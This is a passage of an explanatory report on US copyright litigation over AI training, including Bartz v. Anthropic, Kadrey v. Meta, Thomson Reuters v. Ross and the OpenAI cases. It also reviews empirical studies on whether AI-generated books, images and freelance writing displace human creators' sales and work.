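- **Market dilution.** People use the chatbot to produce thousands of new cookbooks. None of them copies hers, but she sells fewer books because there are so many others.

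Two federal judges in California considered these claims in June 2025, two days apart. The Copyright Office had analyzed them that May in a pre-publication report, which does not bind courts.

| Claimed harm | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that replaces the work | Authors did not claim that copies reached users | Authors could not show it | Counts |
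| Lost licence fees for training | Do not count | Do not count | Count where licensing is available or feasible |
| Market dilution | Does not count | Can count, and may often decide the case, but the authors had no evidence | Counts |

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, downloaded more than seven million pirated ones, and trained its Claude models on books from both sets. Judge William Alsup held that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, even assuming for the purposes of the ruling that the finished models contained compressed copies of the books. The authors who sued had not claimed that users received infringing text, and Alsup said it would be a different case if they had.

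The authors argued that training would produce an explosion of competing works. Alsup replied that the same could be said of teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright exists to encourage original writing, not to protect authors from competition. He also held that the law does not entitle authors to a market in licences for this kind of training.

Alsup treated the pirated library differently. Anthropic had kept pirated books permanently, including some it might never use for training, and he found that each had displaced the sale of a copy. The substitute was the pirated copy itself, rather than a model's output. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. The ruling behind the settlement concerned how Anthropic obtained the books, though the settlement is sometimes taken as the price of training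 on them.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but largely because of what the 13 authors had failed to prove. According to the evidence on direct copying, Meta's Llama models could not produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when an expert tried to make them. Later tests of *Sandman Slim*, whose author gave the case its name, agree with this evidence. But the owner of the Harry Potter copyrights could have brought very different evidence.

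Chhabria rejected the claim for licence fees as circular. Anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for a licence, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the owner could claim it in every fair use case.

Chhabria disagreed sharply with Alsup about dilution. He reasoned that a model lets one person produce a great many books with almost no effort, far more than the few a schoolchild who learns to write well might eventually produce. He thought that generated novels would probably do little damage to sales of Agatha Christie but might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He expected plaintiffs to win the fourth factor on dilution in many cases. The plaintiffs in this case, however, had barely raised it and offered no evidence that it had happened to them.

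The disagreement is about whether the law should treat harm from a work that doesn't copy the original differently when the work came from a model trained on a copy of it. Human writers have always been able to read a hundred thrillers, write another and take readers from all of them without owing anything. Chhabria replies that the developer did make copies, during training, and that the fourth factor covers the effects of that copying. His reading of the statute is coherent, but no court had decided an AI case on it when he wrote.

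The Copyright Office had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. It noted that the statute refers to any effect on the potential market, and warned that the speed and scale of generation could dilute markets for the kinds of work in the training data. It acknowledged that the issue was new.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against a company that had trained an AI system on copyrighted text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. The system was a search engine, not a generative model.

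Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. The opinions themselves are in the public domain. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million opinions.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross trained it:

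1. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions.
2. The people writing the memos used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. To invent an example, "A landlord must repair a common stairway" would become "Must a landlord repair a common stairway?"
3. They labelled the passages great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
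4. Ross converted the memos into training data, from which its program learned which passages answer which questions.

Ross lost even though its finished product returned only passages from public judicial opinions, never showed users a headnote and, as Montgomery-Reeves notes, created no new text. A search of its output for copied headnotes would have found none.

The court held that headnotes are original enough for copyright because editors choose which point to cover and how to word it. It also found that Ross had used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw does. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes Montgomery-Reeves, who accepts that training was an intermediate step that arguably made the use slightly different, but calls the use "minimally transformative at best".

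The evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw was unusually direct. Ross compared its product with Westlaw in advertisements and charged similar prices. Its executives hoped the product would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched. *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, reports that Ross conceded at the June hearing that the two products were the same to a user "at some level".

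The same court had reached the opposite result in April 2026, in a case about building codes. The website UpCodes republished, word for word, copyrighted technical standards that governments had written into law. The court found that this was probably fair use, partly because the standards' owner, ASTM, had not proved that the website took its market. The two decisions suggest that the amount of visible copying may matter little, since UpCodes succeeded despite showing the public entire standards, and Ross failed even though its users saw none of the headnotes. Market evidence doesn't explain the whole difference, because UpCodes also had a distinct purpose, which was to tell people what the law is.

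The trial judge in the Ross case, Bibas (2025), first left fair use for a jury, then changed his mind. He counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, whether or not Thomson Reuters had entered that market. A few months later, Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training. The judges may have differed because they disagreed about how transformative the training was. Thomson Reuters had also used its headnotes to train its own AI search function, so selling or using them as training data was a realistic prospect.

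Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in pending cases, even though the court emphasized that Ross's product was not generative. The reasoning seems most useful to a plaintiff whose work does one specific job that an AI product also does. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), an article on law professor Matthew Sag's website, calls Ross's technology "a decidedly niche application". A general chatbot, by contrast, has thousands of uses, and most don't compete with any particular book or newspaper.

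### The arguments in the OpenAI case

The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling the publishers' and authors' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. As of early November, he had not ruled on the requests for judgment without a trial. According to Rijo, the news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. US law generally sets a minimum of $750 per infringed work for owners who qualify, so if the court counted every work separately, the total would be at least $8.1 billion. The total would be much smaller if the court treated articles published together in one newspaper as a single work, which it might.

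In 2025 Stein refused to dismiss the publishers' claim that the models' outputs were substantially similar to their articles, and he later refused to dismiss a similar claim from authors. The authors' examples included a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. Such a summary could infringe without sharing any long run of words with the novel, so counts of verbatim passages can't measure this kind of copying.

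The *Times* argued from the beginning that readers can get its journalism from chatbots without visiting its website, costing it subscriptions, advertising and licence fees. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that, in their latest filing, the publishers asked Stein not to rule that training is fair use and accused the companies of wanting to freely copy entire articles.

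OpenAI answers that training analyses articles instead of republishing them, and that regurgitation in real conversations is extremely rare, at about one in 833,000 in the disputed sample. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft makes the same fair-use defence for the model behind its Copilot assistant. The US government has sided with both companies, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

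On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs, including the government's. Rijo notes that OpenAI mentioned no brief on the publishers' side and did not state how many briefs the court received. OpenAI is a party to the case and chose the excerpts itself, so they are weak evidence of the balance of opinion.

Stein must follow decisions of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, but not the California rulings or the Ross decision. In 2015 the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool that showed short snippets. Sag, whose brief formally supports neither party, argues that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* only applied the rule behind that decision. On his account, technical copying that does not communicate an author's expression to a new audience is fair use unless it causes significant market harm. The publishers' best reply is that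 Google's tool helped people find books, while a chatbot may answer questions that would otherwise have sent people to a newspaper.

Sag also argues that judges should assess a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. If Stein agrees, the samples of ordinary conversations will matter far more than the tests in which experts sent millions of prompts to make the models copy.

### Licence fees in New York

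The claim for lost fees has a better chance in New York than it had in California. In 1994 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the licence fees Texaco had not paid as market harm, because a workable system for buying photocopying licences existed. It considered only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", to avoid the circular argument that Chhabria later identified.

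OpenAI has signed licensing agreements with several news organisations, including the Associated Press and News Corp. These look like evidence of a market for training rights. Sag replies that a company might pay for access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, and neither would show that a general market exists. He also argues that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. This second argument is less convincing for large publishers, since a developer could negotiate with the *Times* even if it could not find every blogger.

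A later Second Circuit case helps OpenAI more. In 2006 the court let a publisher reproduce small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band, although the posters' owner sold licences for such images. It held that an owner cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use. If Stein finds that training is transformative, the claim for licence fees probably fails. If he doesn't, the Texaco case becomes a serious problem for OpenAI.

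### Is dilution a harm to anyone in particular?

Several of the briefs attack market dilution. Sag calls it a speculative, collective harm for which individual rights are "a poor fit". Copyright gives each owner control over one work, and the owner can sue only over the copying of that work, but dilution isn't tied to any single work.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 romance novels, people use it to generate new ones, and sales of human-written romances fall by 10%. If the developer had left out any one of the novels, the model would have been practically the same, and that novel's author would still have lost 10% of her sales. The model caused her loss, but copying her book contributed almost nothing to it. An author whose novel was never in the training data would lose just as much and have no claim.

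That is a strong objection to dilution as a reason for compensating a particular author, but it is weaker as a reading of the fourth factor. In a 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that judges must look beyond the damage from one act of copying and consider the effect if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. If developers needed permission for every novel, the model in the example might not exist, and the 10% would not be lost. But the Court was concerned with the market for the original and for works adapted from it, and a generated romance that copies nothing is neither the original nor an adaptation.

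Sag accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. A case would be easier if the harm fell on one identifiable owner, for example if a company fine-tuned a model on a single columnist's work and sold the result to newspapers as a cheaper replacement. It would also be easier to prove, because an economist could look for a fall in that columnist's sales instead of estimating what a whole market would have been without AI.

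The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has told the court it agrees that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use. But it argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. On this view, OpenAI could defeat the claims about its model weights and still face liability for the text its search feature reproduces.

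## Do people use model output in place of original work?

The writers who lost *Kadrey v. Meta* had no evidence that generated books had reduced their sales. Researchers have since gathered evidence on whether people like a model's work as much as a person's, and on whether they pay for less human work once a model is available. The answers can differ. A reader may prefer a generated passage in an experiment but never buy a generated book, and a company may stop hiring an illustrator because generated pictures are much cheaper, even if it considers them worse.

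### Imitations of famous authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage to write. They earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the author's complete works and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on them, leaving out the original passages the writers were imitating.

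Readers then compared a human passage with a generated one, both unlabeled, and chose the better written. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the author being imitated and chose the closer imitation. The readers were the 28 writers, who never rated their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

The results appear in the paper as odds ratios, which can make the gaps look larger than they are. For example, the writers' judgments of style after fine-tuning have an odds ratio of 8.16. This figure divides the odds of choosing the generated passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. The generated passage won 74% of the time, since (0.74 / 0.26)² is about 8.1. The same conversion gives these win rates for the generated passages:

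| Judges | Question | Model only prompted | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference, while general readers slightly preferred the generated prose even before fine-tuning. The general readers agreed only a little more often than chance, so their average preference combines very different tastes.

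Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the human work of turning short passages into a coherent novel, which the models could not write on their own at the time.

The human passages in this experiment were also imitations. Readers who preferred GPT-4o's version of Han Kang were comparing it with a trained writer's version, not with Han Kang's own writing. The result is better evidence that a model can replace a hired imitator than that it can replace the original author. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that it casts doubt on Judge Chhabria's view that famous authors have little to fear, but testing that view would require comparing the model's passages with the authors' own.

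Later evidence is mixed. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a similar experiment, where general readers preferred the generated text and experts did so only after the model was fine-tuned. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. But *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that avid readers preferred human translations of 8,000-word book excerpts to AI translations of the same excerpts, though they often found the AI versions readable and could not reliably identify them. Translation is a different task from imitation, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that a preference for a page of AI prose may not extend to a whole book.

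### Sales of self-published novels

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full texts through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales data from one of the five largest publishers. Novels with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the books but earned 11.3% of revenue around their launch. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one took in $643,000.

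From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. This is weaker evidence of crowding than it seems, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The first quarter therefore covers one quarter's releases and the last covers 13. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the sample would have grown 13-fold, and revenue would probably have grown more slowly because older books tend to sell less.

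A fairer comparison counts only each book's pre-orders and first 90 days of sales. By that measure, revenue per book with any sales fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. Among novels with no detected AI text, it fell in seven genres, so the weak sales of AI novels can't be the whole explanation. The exception was the combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror group, where revenue per book without detected AI text rose 35%. AI text had reached that group last and was least common there.

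Chakrabarty and colleagues describe these comparisons as associational. Eight genres are few, and they differ in more than their exposure to AI. The main alternative explanation is a change in readers' tastes, because a surge of interest in fantasy would lift that genre whatever happened in other genres. The team also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places where AI books were rarest and 63% where AI books were most common. Part of that drop occurs because a genre with more AI books has proportionally fewer books without AI text to fill those places.

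Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found less harm to authors. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained detected AI text. These books attracted few readers, judging by an adjusted count of customer ratings. In 2023 the count was about 89% lower for AI books than for others, but only 35% lower when the same author wrote both, so most of the gap came from differences between authors who used AI and those who didn't. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the total value readers got from new books, beyond what they paid, by about 7% in 2025.

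They also tracked authors who first published between 2010 and 2022, allowing for how output normally changes over a career. These authors' output held steady until mid-2023 and then rose. Some of the rise may come from authors using AI themselves. A later version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that these established authors' output of books written without AI stayed stable.

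This finding is compatible with falling revenue, because an author can publish as many novels as before and earn less from each. The two studies are harder to reconcile on readership. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of ratings for human-written books stayed roughly constant across release years, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue fell. One difference is that the first study covers every category of e-book and the second covers only genre fiction.

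Both studies also depend on the same detector, Pangram. In the experiment with famous authors, it flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. If some novelists fine-tune their own models, both studies may count their books as human-written.

### Stock photographs and anime art

The strongest evidence that generated works take sales from human ones comes from stock images. In December 2022 a large stock-image site announced that it would accept labelled AI pictures, except those of brands, because of legal concerns. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used this exception as a control in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, comparing 395 search terms for brands, such as Starbucks, with more than 1,400 ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball".

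Once the policy took effect six months later, total sales under the ordinary terms rose by about 48% relative to the brand terms. Sales of images made without AI fell by about 32%. (These percentages are e^0.390 − 1 and e^−0.379 − 1, calculated from the paper's logarithmic estimates.) The site charges the same for every image, so buyers did not choose AI pictures to save money.

Human artists also uploaded about 20% fewer images, which would reduce their sales even if buyers' preferences hadn't changed. But the share of their new images that sold also fell, by 5.6 percentage points, which suggests competition. The main weakness of the result is that brand images may be a poor control. Before the change, 82% of new brand images sold, compared with 24% of the others, and buyers or artists might have moved between the two groups. Goldberg and Lam got largely consistent results when they chose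 the controls differently. The size of the artists' losses is less clear, because some of those who stopped uploading photographs may have switched to AI images.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a smaller effect on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. In October 2022, NovelAI launched an image generator that was good at single pictures but poor at keeping a character consistent from panel to panel. A month later, AI made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv and 4% of new comics. Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, leaving out the few who used AI. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', and by 14.3% among illustrators who linked to a page where they sold work or subscriptions.

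Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less. Both uploads and bookmarks fell more for franchises in which AI pictures had become more common, which supports the view that competition caused the declines. Illustrators may instead have withheld work in protest or to keep it out of training data, though this would not directly explain the drop in bookmarks. Or AI users may have moved to franchises at the height of their popularity, just before interest would have faded anyway. The study measures attention and output, not income.

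*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) used the sudden leak of an image generator as a natural experiment in the market for commissioned art. Average prices fell, but orders rose enough to increase total revenue, mostly because of cheap personal commissions. Established creators kept most of the market. Revenue probably rose because artists could use the generator themselves and serve clients who had previously found commissions too expensive. The increase does not show that artists earned more per hour, since they filled more orders at lower prices. On Pixiv, by contrast, fewer than 0.5% of established creators adopted AI, so nearly all faced the new competition without it.

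### Freelance writing and artists' pay

Job data measure lost commissions, not lost sales of existing works. When a shop has ChatGPT write its product descriptions instead of hiring a writer, writers lose work, but sales of the books and articles in the training data may not change.

The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job listings posted between July 2021 and July 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, listings for easily automated jobs fell by an average of 21% compared with listings for manual-intensive ones. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study of freelancers. Those in occupations more exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after the release of new AI software in 2022. Experienced freelancers had especially large losses.

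The main alternative explanation is a weak economy. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that an economic contraction could explain falling demand for exposed work, and cites a Danish study in which AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among early-career workers. Comparing automatable jobs with manual ones controls for a general slump, but not for one that cuts marketing and software budgets most.

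Writing is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, and the decline in writing work has continued. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that listings for content writing on the freelance site Upwork fell sharply between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This comparison has no unaffected control group, and changes in clients' needs and in specialised software also affect which jobs people advertise, according to the paper.

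For artists more broadly, *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* finds little sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations through 2023, though some estimates show weaker employment growth. That period ended before most of today's tools existed. In a more recent Japanese survey of about 300 visual creators, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22% said generative AI had reduced their income in the past year. Respondents judged the cause of their own losses, and creators who have lost work may be more likely to answer.

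### Are generated works more alike?

A model can replace less human work when its outputs are too similar. A reader who wants another familiar romance may be happy with a formulaic one, but nearly identical novels can't replace a hundred different ones.

Measurements conflict on whether AI reduces variety. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research in which writers who relied on AI produced a less diverse body of work. In brainstorming experiments, models' ideas have also been less varied than people's. But *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found the opposite for fiction. Measured by average cosine similarity within each genre, generated prize-style fiction, science fiction and mysteries were each less alike than the human-written texts.

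The prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. The prize-style stories, whose prompts included individual biographies, were the most varied. In the brainstorming experiments, techniques such as assigning the model different personas raised variety almost to the human level. A person who sends one short prompt a thousand times would probably get much less variety. The similarity score may also reflect subject matter more than prose, so two stories with different settings could score as different even if they share stock phrases.

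AI pictures increased the variety of the stock images. Goldberg and Lam found that the similarity of new images to older ones under the same search term fell by 0.023, from an average of about 0.66. Images made without AI became slightly less varied, probably because some human artists had left.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how closely best-selling novels resemble earlier books. They counted expressions of at least five words that occur in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such expressions covered 45.0% of the text of the 50 best-selling AI novels, 37.7% of the 50 best-selling self-published novels with no AI text, and 19.1% of a sample of prize-winning or prize-nominated fiction.

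The high figure for human best-sellers shows that most of this overlap is ordinary in genre fiction. As with the five-word matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a short match doesn't show where the words came from. Google's collection may also include AI-written books, so some AI novels may be matching one another. The measure is stronger evidence that successful AI novels use familiar phrasing than that they copied it from particular authors.

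### Separating competition from copying

None of the sales studies shows that copying caused the losses. A developer could train a model only on licensed books and out-of-copyright novels, and people could still use it to write thrillers. If those thrillers sold as well as ones written with a model trained on unlicensed copies, a ban on unlicensed copying would not have saved human authors' sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a licensing scheme could make displacement worse.

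In music and news, too, a fall in streams or visits would not show that training was the cause. Listeners could switch to songs from a model trained entirely on licensed recordings. A chatbot that searches the web could keep readers away from a newspaper's site even if its model had never trained on the newspaper.

Suppose an author would sell 10,000 books a year if generative models did not exist. A model trained on everything except her books would reduce that to 8,000, and one trained on her books as well would reduce it to 7,500. She has lost 2,500 sales to AI, but the copying of her work accounts for only 500 of them. The sales studies try to estimate the total loss of 2,500, but showing that copying her books harmed her requires an estimate of the 500.

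According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, Judge Chhabria asked how the threat to the plaintiffs' market would differ if developers could not copy their books. A developer could answer this for individual authors by choosing at random whose books to leave out of a training set, much as the *Hubble* researchers chose which passages to insert. Economists could then compare the later sales of the included and excluded authors. This design would miss any harm that fell equally on both groups, such as competition from large numbers of cheap novels. Measuring that harm would require a second model trained without any unlicensed books, and a separate market in which people used only that model.

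The experiment with famous authors comes closest to testing the effect of copying, because it compares models with and without extra training on an author's books. But the ordinary version of GPT-4o may already have been trained on some of the same books. No model was fine-tuned on a different author or on public-domain fiction, so some of the improvement may come from training on good prose of any kind. The experiment also measured readers' preferences rather than sales.

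Jia and Nagaraj (2025) estimated how including a book in training data affects a model's knowledge of it. They compared books inside and outside the pirated Books3 collection, using patterns in publication years to separate the effect of inclusion from other differences between the books. The models had to fill in a character's missing name in a short passage. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag's critique of the study, gives the estimated improvement from inclusion as 21% to 23% for GPT models, 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model, and no detectable improvement for the smaller Llama. The effect was larger for less popular books, which have fewer reviews and summaries elsewhere in the training data. The study didn't test whether a model could write a novel that replaces the original, so these percentages don't measure lost sales.

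In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose that an output should infringe on a work only if the model could not have produced it without that work in the corpus. In a simple version of their mathematical model, works are points on a line, and a generative model can produce anything between two of them. With works at 0, 1, 9 and 10, it can produce anything from 0 to 10. Without the work at 0, the range is 1 to 10, and without the work at 10, it is 0 to 9. Everything between 1 and 9 remains possible whichever single work is removed, so only a fifth of the original range depends on any one work.

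Liang and Lu prove that if highly unusual works are rare enough, the share of outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows. If distinct works keep appearing, that share may never reach zero. Their rule removes one work at a time, as Dai and Gifford's test on images does, so it would permit an output that depends on thousands of romance novels together but on none in particular. A highly distinctive author would therefore have a stronger claim under this rule than a writer of formulaic fiction, although the best evidence of falling book revenue comes from genre fiction.
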